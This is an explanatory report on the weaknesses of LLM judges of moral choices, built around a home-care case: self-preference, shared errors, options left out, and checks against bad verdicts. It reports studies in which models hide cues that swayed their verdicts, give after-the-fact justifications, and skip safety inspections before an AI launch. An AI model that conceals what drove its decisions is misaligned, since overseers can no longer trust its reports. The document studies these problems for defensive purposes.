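| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

More training data from the related model meant more leakage, and the researchers found no safe minimum.

The judges can apparently favour their students' text without recognising it. When asked to identify a related student's text, they did no better than guessing, with accuracies from 29.8% to 53.2%. A small text classifier, though, could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. The students' text therefore carried clear traces of its source, and the judges could respond to those traces without being able to identify the source.

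A discernment model can cause leakage even if it writes none of the training data. In another test, the students learned from pairs of existing responses, and the related model only chose the better response in each pair. The average leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the students learned from text the related model had written. A developer creates the same situation by using one judge both to label actions and to evaluate the model trained on those labels. A favourable evaluation would then partly show that the model had learned the judge's preferences, and the judge could rate behaviour learned from its own mistakes as good.

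### Disguising the author and other remedies

A developer can make an author harder to recognise by changing the wording. Mahbub and Feng had a separate model replace just two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. In cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, this made it more likely to choose the correct one:

| Judge | Original wording | Two synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
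| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The synonyms didn't seem to work by making the answers worse. People who compared 500 answers with their reworded versions saw no difference in quality, and the rewording affected judges much less when neither answer was their own. But the gains are modest, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. When the cases where the judge's own answer was right are also included, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, by up to 2.8 points.

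Heavier rewriting has had mixed results. When Li and colleagues used a separate model to remove each student's characteristic style, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% between GPT and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% between Llama and Gemini. Paraphrasing did not help in a different test, which used pairs that people had labelled and measured how much more often a judge wrongly chose its relative's student than wrongly rejected it.

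| Remedy | Excess errors in the student's favour, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Paraphrasing the responses | 18.7 |
| Changing the prompt | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Correcting scores with a separate set of examples | 7.3 |

The correction worked best by far, but the developer has to set aside examples to measure the judge's bias. A home-care agency could use past cases for this if it had suitable pairs of actions from both models.

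A judge that rewrites its rival's answer can make the bias worse. For the home-care pair, a model unrelated to the judge or to either option's writer could put both actions into the same short format. Someone should then compare the new versions with the originals, because shortening "ask the client's permission, then tell the daughter" to "tell the daughter" would make the style more neutral but change the moral choice.

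Judging one criterion at a time may also help. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of each judge's five choices. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have improved much less on average. A discernment model could compare two actions on each of its principles in the same way.

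Having the judge reason before its verdict is a less dependable way to reduce self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the results were inconsistent, and reasoning seemed to increase the bias of Qwen models. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

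The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different family from the models that wrote the options. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests using one family of models only for judging, never in the systems under test, but warns that the bias may persist because different companies train on much of the same text. A panel of judges from several families is another option.

### Evidence on moral choices

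These experiments tested judges on general questions, reading comprehension, code, medical answers and story elements. None tested choices between two actions by moral principles, so any figure for moral choices is an extrapolation.

The problem may be worse in cases like the home-care one, where nobody can check the answer, because a judge's preferences can then influence its choice more. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and more on subjective ones, such as writing. They also sorted the judges' stated reasons by topic and found more leakage where the reasons concerned fairness than where they concerned completeness.

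An action can be described in a dozen words, which leaves less room for a recognisable style than a full essay does. The story-element study found almost no self-preference when the judges saw only each other's choices. But those choices were creative, and the judges may have stronger preferences about when to break a confidence.

Results may not carry over even between ordinary subjects. Casu and colleagues cite earlier work in which Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured its own programming answers but disfavoured its own medical ones. Developers will have to test a judge on moral choices to learn how it behaves on them.

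One way to test for this bias is to have two models, one related to the judge and one unrelated, each write out both home-care actions. The judge then compares the related model's version of telling the daughter with the unrelated model's version of booking the nurse, and afterwards the reverse. Showing each pair in both orders gives four verdicts per case. If the judge books the nurse in all four, authorship probably didn't decide the matter. If it always picks the action the related model wrote, the verdicts are little evidence of which action the principles favour. The test can't detect a leaning towards keeping confidences that the judge shares with related models, because such a judge would book the nurse whichever model wrote that option.

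## Errors the judge shares with the option writer, and options left out

A judge can ignore who wrote each action and still repeat the option writer's mistakes. If both models wrongly rate another day without the client's heart medicine as safe, the option writer will propose a nurse's call for tomorrow and the judge will not count the delay as a risk. The client could then come to harm even if the judge applied all three principles correctly.

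The verdict also depends on which actions the option writer left out. Neither action in the home-care example involves asking the client whether the assistant may phone her daughter, or getting a nurse to call today.

### Mistakes that models share

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so researchers look at the questions both get wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random picks among the wrong answers. On a second set, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

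That measure is useless for a question with only two answers, because two models that both get it wrong must agree. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) propose chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, which also works for such questions. It has the same form as kappa (κ), but the agreement expected by chance depends on how accurate the two models are.

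Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each samples an answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies as these two. With two possible answers, it is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂), where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer.

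Suppose that 100 home-care cases each depend on a yes/no medical question, such as whether the client can safely wait a day. The option writer and the judge each get 20 wrong, and both are always certain of their answers. If their mistakes were independent, they would share about 4, and the judge could catch the option writer's other 16. They would agree on about 68 cases, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they instead share 12 mistakes, they agree on 84 cases, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and the judge can catch only 8 of the option writer's mistakes.

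To see whether this affects judging, Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The more a model's multiple-choice answers resembled the judge's, the higher the judge marked it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Some of the effect is probably family preference, since the comparison included related models, and the study can't show that similarity caused the higher marks.

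Kim and colleagues describe a simpler mechanism that doesn't involve favouritism. A judge without an answer key accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one, and rejects a right answer to a question it would have got wrong. Their judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. An option writer's correct proposal for urgent action on a dangerous drug could lose to a milder one because the judge knew less about the drug than the writer did.

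### Whether stronger models share more mistakes

Both studies found more overlap among more accurate models. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

In Kim and colleagues' regression on the 71 models, when two models are both wrong, they agree about 2 points more often if they share a developer and about 13.5 points more often if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Choosing a strong judge from another company may therefore do less to avoid shared mistakes than it seems to. But part of the 13.5-point increase could come from faulty answer keys, because two accurate models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong.

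Those models are from early 2025 or before, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They took Jev's 84 most confident wrong ratings, in tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies, and had three ordinary AI judges rate the same items. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their mistakes were independent. Neither more reasoning nor more expensive models from the same companies helped.

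"Wrong" here means different from the human label. Most of these items that had several raters had split ratings, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. A developer still learns little when a second judge confirms a confident verdict, because it would probably have confirmed a mistaken one too.

Judging an action also means predicting its consequences, and models make similar mistakes when they predict. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If one model is too optimistic about whether the client will take a nurse's advice, the others probably are too.

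Adding judges from more companies helps only a little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine judges from seven model families, asked how one sentence relates to another, gave about as much information as two independent judges would. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing families did not by itself make errors independent when all the judges had the same prompt.

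### Shared values

Models can also share a moral leaning, which is harder to detect because there may be no right answer to compare it with. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave five American and five Chinese models 3,000 situations from Reddit, each with several choices among four actions. Each action expressed one of ten values, such as security or benevolence. The researchers counted how often each model chose each value, and these profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. Between pairs of people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

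The contrast makes people look more different than they are. Each person answered about 110 questions, whereas most models answered 15,000, so the human profiles contain far more noise. The average human profile also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average model profile. Matching profiles don't guarantee matching verdicts, since two models could both choose security in 12% of cases but never in the same case.

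Models may also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) asked people and models to select the moral principles behind their judgements. It measured overlap as the number of principles both selected divided by the number either selected. The leading models overlapped with each other much more than with people. Overlap between models and people was lowest, at 0.235, for principles of duty. In the home-care case, duty is the most obvious reason to keep a confidence, so two judges could agree about the nurse for reasons that few care workers would give.

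Models from different companies differ in how wrong they rate the same acts. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025), 21 models rated 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing. Models from the same company rated them similarly, and OpenAI's were especially lenient about disloyalty. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, most models were harder on cruelty and unfairness and easier on disloyalty and disobedience. Within each company, larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. The study used one human sample and fairly few questions, so these findings are tentative.

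Models also differ over trade-offs. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, had models and people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. When one patient was better placed in every respect, nearly all of them chose that patient. When the patients' advantages conflicted, people generally put age before drinking habits but made exceptions. DeepSeek's models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. A discernment model is most useful when principles conflict, which seems to be when the choice of model affects the verdict most.

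### Actions that nobody proposed

The judge only picks the better of two actions, and a third might be better than both. Each action in the table gets one point for each principle it serves well, assuming that a nurse is available today and would help as much as the daughter would.

| Action | Health | Client's choices | Confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell the daughter today | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: book a nurse's call for tomorrow | 0 | 1 | 1 |
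| C: get a nurse to call today | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The principles conflict over A and B, and the verdict depends on the composition rule. C strictly dominates both, so choosing it requires no trade-off. A judge that sees only A and B might carefully explain an unnecessary trade-off between them.

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept a central aim of both sides. The other reframed the problem, for example by involving someone the dilemma had left out. People preferred one of the added options to both original ones about 60% of the time. The main exception was advice about safety and security, where the added options were seldom popular.

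The models' choices depended heavily on who had written the additions:

| Who chose | Chose an addition written by people | Chose an addition written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Average of all 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

Models from other companies favoured GPT-5's options nearly as much as GPT-5 did, so self-preference can't be the main explanation. The models may all favour options written in a certain way, or GPT-5's options may have been better. The two kinds of addition also belonged to different dilemmas, so differences between the dilemmas could explain some of the gap. But people's choices barely changed, which suggests that models respond to something in these options that people care less about.

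The option writer can influence the result by leaving options out, even if nothing it proposes is false. A judge would choose booking the nurse for tomorrow over doing nothing, but not over getting a nurse today. If a developer trains another model on only the first comparison, that model learns to favour a day's delay. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) cites earlier research finding that adding an option can also change how people rank the existing ones.

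### Omitted consequences and slanted descriptions

If a description leaves out a consequence, the judge applies the principles to incomplete facts. When stopping the drug is dangerous but the description omits this, B can win by strict dominance even though A is much better for the client's health. A judge can probably guess many everyday consequences, so an omission is likely to do more damage when the missing fact is specific to the case, such as which drug the client takes.

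A judge's decision can also depend on whether a description states a fact or leaves the judge to infer it. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tested this with 100 everyday dilemmas. The prompt either stated the race and gender of the person affected by the decision or made the model work them out from a logic puzzle. With the puzzle, decisions shifted against that person 4.4 percentage points more often, while shifts in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The effect remained when the researchers counted only cases where the model had solved the puzzle correctly. It varied between models, and three shifted the other way.

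A flattering description can change the verdict without leaving anything out. "Arrange prompt clinical follow-up" is a fair description of a call tomorrow morning, but "prompt" might lead the judge to give B full marks for health. A developer can measure slant by adding one favourable remark and leaving every event, action and outcome unchanged. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this with narrators who justified themselves, and the remarks often backfired.

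An option writer might also deliberately mislead the judge, so a developer shouldn't rely on the option writer's description alone when the stakes are high.

### Leave to choose neither

A developer can let the judge answer "neither" when both actions are unacceptable or a better one is clearly available. This differs from "undecided", which means that the principles don't settle the choice between the two.

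Judges readily choose "none of the above" when the other options are absurd, but do so much less when they are plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three decision models on lists whose only correct option was "none of the above". When the other options came from unrelated questions, the models chose "none" 93% to 100% of the time. When the options were passages on the right topic that didn't support the answer, they chose it 79% to 88% of the time. The models did worst on human rights cases in which the court had found no violation. Asked which articles of the European Convention the facts violated, they chose "none" only 7% to 37% of the time. Without that option, they named an article with an average confidence of 0.83 to 0.87.

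The home-care pair is more like the court cases, because both actions sound reasonable. High confidence in one of them would not show that it is acceptable. But these models answer without writing any reasoning, and a judge that reasons first might reject both more often.

Ordinary language models also rarely declined to choose in the kidney study, where Dickerson and colleagues let them flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People used the coin in most kinds of case. Rewording the option as "Neither patient deserves the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. Fine-tuning four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions made them decline more often, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they chose a patient in over 75% of the cases where the person had not.

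Those models are from 2025 or earlier, and clear instructions can make a large difference. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol an explicit rule for withholding a verdict, it named no winners on conflicting pairs. A judge can also withhold too often, as did the versions of Mistral-3-8B that declined to choose in nearly every dilemma. A developer should therefore tell the judge when to reject both actions. One possible rule is to reject both if the judge can name an available action that strictly dominates them. This makes the judge look for a third action, and a person can check the one it names.

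### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy deals with all of these problems.

| Remedy | Missing action | Missing fact | Flattering wording | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options from an independent writer | Often helps | Sometimes helps | Little help | Helps if the writer's mistakes differ |
| Neutral restatement of both actions | No help | No help | Helps most | No help |
| Facts supplied separately | Little help | Helps most | Helps partly | Helps if the mistake is factual |
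| Leave to reject both | Helps if the judge notices | Helps if the judge notices | Little help | Little help |

Another model can serve as the independent writer. In comparisons by Choi and colleagues, evaluators preferred compromises by GPT-5 to the alternatives 58% of the time and compromises by people 29% of the time. The gap was larger for reframed options, at 68% and 24%, but GPT-5's were no more feasible than the human ones. The human writers were graduate students and graduates doing a writing exercise, so an experienced care worker might do better. Such a worker would also be less likely to share the judge's mistakes and would know whether a nurse can call today.

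*Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models act on their own moral judgement, gives a useful pattern for neutral restatement. It describes each option plainly, without evaluative words, and labels the options with neutral letters in a random order. For the home-care pair, "prompt clinical follow-up" would become "a nurse phones the client tomorrow at 10 a.m.". Most of the study's cases also include an option to hold, ask or escalate, which gives the judge a more useful choice than "neither". Restating an option can't correct errors in the original description or restore a fact that the option writer left out.

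Supplying facts separately is probably the most valuable remedy for the home-care case, because the choice depends so much on the drug. The facts should come from the medication record or a pharmacist. If the developer asks another language model instead, that model may make the same factual error as the first two.

These remedies work best if the agency first collects the facts, so that whoever writes the options can use them, and then has the actions restated before the judge sees them. If the judge still rejects both actions, someone has to propose new ones. A home-care assistant also needs a safe default, such as phoning the on-call nurse, because the client is still without her medicine while someone works out better options.

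## Whether the explanation gives the real reasons

A discernment model explains its verdicts, but the explanation is more text from the same model, not a record of the computation that chose the action. Suppose the judge chooses to book the nurse and explains that the client asked for silence. Her request may have been the real reason, or the judge may have picked that action because it was listed second and then produced a reason that fits.

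### Plausible, supporting and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it sensible. It supports the verdict if its reasons, taken as true, favour the chosen action under the stated principles. It is faithful if it states what actually produced the verdict. "The client asked for silence" is a plausible reason for booking the nurse, and it supports that choice, but it is unfaithful if the judge would have booked the nurse even if the client had not asked for silence.

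*RFEval* (2026) uses two checks to test whether a model's explanation gives its real reasons. First, the reasoning must support the answer. Second, inserting a contrary argument must change either the reasoning that follows or the answer. A model can easily pass the first check and fail the second.

Explanations can also become more plausible and less faithful at the same time. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models were better at this, but guiding the models with rationales in the prompt made their edits look more like human reasons and change the decision less often.

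Moral language is particularly easy to produce. Kohlberg's theory of moral development has six stages, running from fear of punishment to universal principles. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used these stages to classify more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. About 86% fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people, and the average stage barely varied between dilemmas. Some models also gave high-stage justifications for actions that the researchers linked to lower stages. This finding is less reliable, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend the same action at any stage. The uniformity is more useful to know about, because if a model appeals to human dignity in nearly every case, the appeal is weak evidence of what decided a particular one.

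### Reasoning before the verdict and explaining after it

If a judge without hidden reasoning gives its verdict before its explanation, the explanation can't influence the verdict but can be influenced by it. If the judge reasons first, its reasoning can affect the verdict.

*MoReBench* (2025) tested how much a model's written reasoning affects its choice. Experts in moral philosophy wrote arguments for both actions in 30 dilemmas, and the researchers replaced three models' own reasoning with these arguments. The models changed their choice in about 1% to 10% of cases when the argument favoured the action they had already chosen, and in 81% to 92% when it favoured the other action.

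Reasoning written before the verdict can strongly influence it, but may still leave out the verdict's real cause. A judge that favours whichever action comes first might write arguments for that action and then follow them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on models' internal activity that found some models settle on an answer early but keep writing reasoning.

### The trolley study

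In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the reasoning models give before a moral choice with the explanations they give after it. They wrote 640 versions of a trolley problem in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups had one to five members and differed in age, gender, social status or fitness. Dozens of models answered, either reasoning first or explaining their choice afterwards.

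Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the reasons using a list of 16:

| Reasons about consequences | Reasons about duties |
|---|---|
| Save the most lives | Treat everyone equally |
| Save the most years of life | Save the vulnerable |
| Future contribution to society | Save the underprivileged |
| Past contribution to society | Punish wrongdoing |
| Number of dependents | Follow the law |
| Hope | Pick at random |
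| Inspiration | Favour humans |
| Save the strong | Respect animal rights |

Some of these placements are debatable. Rewarding a past contribution sounds more like a duty than a consequence, and the researchers accept that saving the vulnerable could fit either column.

Each answer then gets a score, where *C*, *D* and *O* are the weights of its reasons about consequences, duties and anything else:

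score = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D* + *O*)

The most prominent reason has a weight of 1, the next ½, the next ⅓, and so on. Scores range from +1, when every reason concerns consequences, to −1, when every reason concerns duties. An answer that appeals first to the number of lives (a consequence) and then to equality (a duty) scores (1 − 0.5) / 1.5, or 0.33.

| What distinguished the groups | Reasoning before the choice | Explanation after it |
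|---|---|---|
| All cases | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| Age | +0.36 | +0.58 |
| Gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Social status | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Fitness | +0.03 | +0.24 |

Samway and colleagues describe the earlier reasoning as favouring duties, but by their figures it was close to balanced and leaned slightly towards consequences. The later explanations leaned towards consequences much more.

The order of reasoning and deciding also affected the choices. When the groups differed in size, models saved the larger one 79% of the time if they reasoned first and 64% if they decided first. Yet the models that decided first talked more about consequences in their explanations. The researchers suspect that these models chose by learned associations, for example about doctors and criminals, and built a justification afterwards.

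The shift makes that a reasonable guess, but it doesn't prove that any particular explanation was false, because the two formats were separate runs that often ended in different choices. A model that saves one doctor over two criminals may really have based its choice on future contributions. A better clue is that the reasons a model gave before choosing were more closely related to how often it saved the larger group than the reasons it gave afterwards were.

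An agency that reads a judge's explanations to learn whether the judge puts health before confidentiality could get a different answer depending on the format.

### Whether models mention what swayed them

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by adding a cue that should not affect the answer, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they planted cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The cues systematically shifted models' answers, but the models' step-by-step reasoning did not mention them.

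Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the method to models trained to reason at length, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length is not evidence that an explanation gives the real reasons.

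Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the lowest and highest rates. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates depend partly on the classification method. Three methods applied to the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

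Young also searched for words that referred to the hints. They appeared in about 87.5% of the models' thinking, the text they write before answering, but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, though some of it could come from final answers being shorter. Either way, a developer who stores only a judge's final explanation may lose most of the evidence about what influenced it. With closed models, the stored thinking may itself be a summary, which can also leave things out.

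Judges that compare two texts have done worse than this. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They attached invented labels to the texts, then swapped the labels. When the first factual answer was dated 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. With the dates reversed, it chose the first 42% of the time. Attributing an answer to an expert instead of an unknown source shifted the choices by 18 points. None of the explanations mentioned a label.

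The dates must have changed at least 30 of the 100 verdicts to produce the 30-point shift, so a lack of effect can't explain why the judges didn't mention them. The prompt may have encouraged the omission, though, by instructing the judges to consider correctness and clarity and to explain briefly.

A follow-up with six judges, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), found some exceptions. On factual answers, 46% of Gemma-3-27B's explanations and 57% of Qwen3-235B's mentioned the dates. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points, respectively, so mentioning a cue did not stop it from having an effect. On stories, none of Gemma's explanations and 5% of Qwen's mentioned the dates. None of Claude 3 Haiku's did either, though its verdicts on stories shifted by 71 points.

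These judges are fairly old. The closest test on recent models is Tafveez's *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), in which GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose between inspecting safety evidence before launching an AI system and launching it straight away. Tafveez took cases where a model had skipped the inspection, changed one feature at a time, and compared the model's new choice with its new explanation.

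Removing the cost of inspection reversed 91% to 100% of these choices, and nearly every explanation mentioned the change. Telling the model that a named report might exist, instead of referring to general background records, reversed 48% to 80%, but only 20% to 68% of explanations mentioned it. By contrast, when Tafveez raised the chance of a problem to 70%, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in over 90% of its explanations but changed its choice in only 30% of cases.

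The probability result is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the result about the report, because Sonnet may have taken the higher risk into account and still found the inspection too expensive. Tafveez also picked cases where an edit was likely to matter, so the percentages don't describe the models' decisions in general. They do show that current models can leave out of their explanations something that changes their choice between two actions.

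### Writing down the evidence first

A developer can make it harder for a judge to choose reasons to suit a verdict it has already reached. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) required judges to write notes with quotations on each criterion before stating any preference. The judges could not edit the notes afterwards and had to base their scores on the notes alone.

The researchers gave five small models pairs of nearly equivalent summaries with misleading labels about who wrote them, then revealed the true labels. In response, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with an ordinary prompt, but 5% to 22% with locked notes. Asking them to consider the same criteria without locking notes barely reduced the changes.

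Part of this gain probably comes from ties. Before seeing any labels, judges with locked notes called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, while judges with the ordinary prompt almost never did. For the home-care pair, the notes would record what the case file contains about the drug and the client's request, and the judge would compare the actions using only those notes.

### Three tests on the home-care pair

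Anyone who can edit the judge's prompt can check an explanation without access to the model's internals. Suppose the judge picks booking the nurse and gives two reasons: the assistant should keep the client's confidence, and one more day without the drug is tolerable.

One test is to delete "keep confidences" from the principles and run the case again. If the judge now tells the daughter and cites health, its verdict and explanation have changed together, which is good evidence that the principle mattered. If it books the nurse again and cites the client's choices, the result is ambiguous. The judge might prefer booking the nurse whatever the principles are, and be citing the client's choices as an excuse. But a judge that ranks confidences first, choices second and health third would do the same, and its original explanation would have been faithful.

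Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of decisions made by explicit rules. In one example, a family is refused public housing because it has too much money and a suitable home of its own, either of which is enough to bar it. A model correctly gave the family's assets as a reason, but reducing them would not have helped, because the family would still be refused for having the home. In 37% of the explanations that fully covered at least one true reason, changing the facts cited could not have reversed the decision.

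The remedy for the home-care pair is to delete the principles about confidences and choices together, leaving only the one about health. If the judge still chooses booking the nurse, either it rates a nurse's call tomorrow as better for the client's health, or it is using something outside the principle set.

Another test is to change the fact the explanation relies on. The developer could add that a pharmacist has confirmed that stopping this drug suddenly is dangerous. If the judge still calls the delay tolerable, it has ignored the new fact. If it chooses to book the nurse again but now argues that keeping a confidence outweighs even a serious risk, it is at least consistent, but its earlier remark about the delay probably wasn't what decided the case.

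The edit should change only one thing, which is hard to do. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) acknowledges that switching a cue in its own experiment also changed whether the cue agreed with the answer. Similarly, if the developer writes that the client doesn't mind her daughter knowing, the edit removes both the objection based on confidences and the one based on her choices, so the result can't show which of them mattered.

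The developer can also swap the order of the actions. If the verdict changes, the order affected it, whatever reasons the judge gave. Those reasons may still be true, as Claude Opus 4.6's usually were when it picked the sounder research plan in only one order. If the judge chooses to book the nurse both times but cites confidentiality in one order and health in the other, at least one of the explanations is probably incomplete.

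Judges also vary from run to run, so each version of the case needs several runs. Token probabilities, where available, give a finer measure than the verdict. If deleting "keep confidences" lowers the probability of booking the nurse from 0.90 to 0.60, the principle affected the judgment even though the verdict stayed the same.

The developer could also ask the judge which change would reverse its verdict, then test that change. The question should come in the same conversation as the verdict, because pasting the verdict into a new one can lead the model to justify an answer it may never have chosen. An explanation that passes all these tests may still be unfaithful, because the tests cover only the influences that somebody thought to vary.

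### Explanations read off a rule

When a program turns scores into a verdict, it can print the actual reason for that step. With the home-care scores used earlier, for example, it could report that the nurse won because health had less than half of the total weight. GenEth's explanations are also faithful, because each names the clause that decided the case.

This covers only the step from scores to verdict. If a misleading label in the case file led the model to score the difference in health as 1 point instead of 5, the arithmetic would still be correct, and the printed explanation would not show that the label had affected the score. Young mentions an earlier system that translated whole questions into program code, which makes the reasoning verifiable, but notes that this doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can put into symbols. Whether an action "respects" a client is probably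 one of these questions.

The program should also write the explanation, or at least give the model all the reasons. Arunkumar V compared 20 language models that explained refusals from the written rules. In 92% to 99% of cases where several reasons applied, the leading models cited something that could reverse the decision. The average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Three smaller models averaged 95% when the prompt gave them every reason.

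Asking another judge whether an explanation is correct often fails to catch incomplete ones. When GPT-6 Luna rated explanations for correctness, in only 62% of comparisons did it score one that could reverse the refusal above one that couldn't, and guessing would give 50%. Asking whether acting on the explanation would work raised this to 97%. A reviewer of the home-care verdict should likewise ask what would have to change for the judge to choose telling the daughter.

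### What an unfaithful explanation is good for

An explanation can be useful even if it played no part in the verdict, because it gives people an argument to check. If the judge writes that one more day without the drug is tolerable, a pharmacist can say whether that is true. If it is false, the agency has a reason to reconsider booking the nurse, whatever led the judge to choose that action. If the argument is sound and the facts are right, the action may well be right for this client.

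The explanation is a much poorer guide to the judge's other verdicts. Someone auditing GPT-4o by reading its explanations in *The Silent Judge* would have found only remarks about the quality of the texts and wrongly concluded that the labels had no effect. An agency could likewise read a hundred thoughtful paragraphs about confidentiality and miss that the judge mostly picks the action listed second. Training another model on such explanations could also teach it to give reasons that don't match its choices.

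*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) still found that explanations helped people predict how a model would answer altered versions of a question, and made them more confident. That confidence is partly justified, since the predictions improved, but it becomes a problem when a reader treats a well-argued explanation as proof that the judge is unbiased. A care coordinator could better assess each explanation if the agency also showed which edits to the case had changed the verdict and which had not.

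## Checks that catch a bad verdict

A judge can give a convincing explanation for a bad verdict, so a developer needs checks that don't rely on the explanation. The developer can combine several checks that need few resources into one procedure and have a person decide the cases that fail it.

### One procedure for the home-care pair

A model unrelated to the judges and the option writer first restates both actions in the same plain format, and a second call compares the new versions with the originals. A judge then scores the two actions on one principle at a time, and a program combines the scores using the agency's declared rule. The judge repeats this with the actions in the other order, and judges from two other model families also score them in both orders. If all six results favor the same action, the program accepts it, and otherwise a person decides.

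| Step | Catches | Misses | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate both actions | Flattering or familiar wording | Missing facts and options | 2 |
| Judge each principle separately | One strong impression colouring every score | A principle the judge misreads | 3 per judge and order |
| Combine by a declared rule | Undeclared trade-offs | Wrong scores | None |
| Repeat in the other order | Verdicts that depend on position | Stable mistakes | Doubles the judging |
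| Add two judges from other families | One family's mistakes and preferences | Mistakes all three share | Triples the judging |
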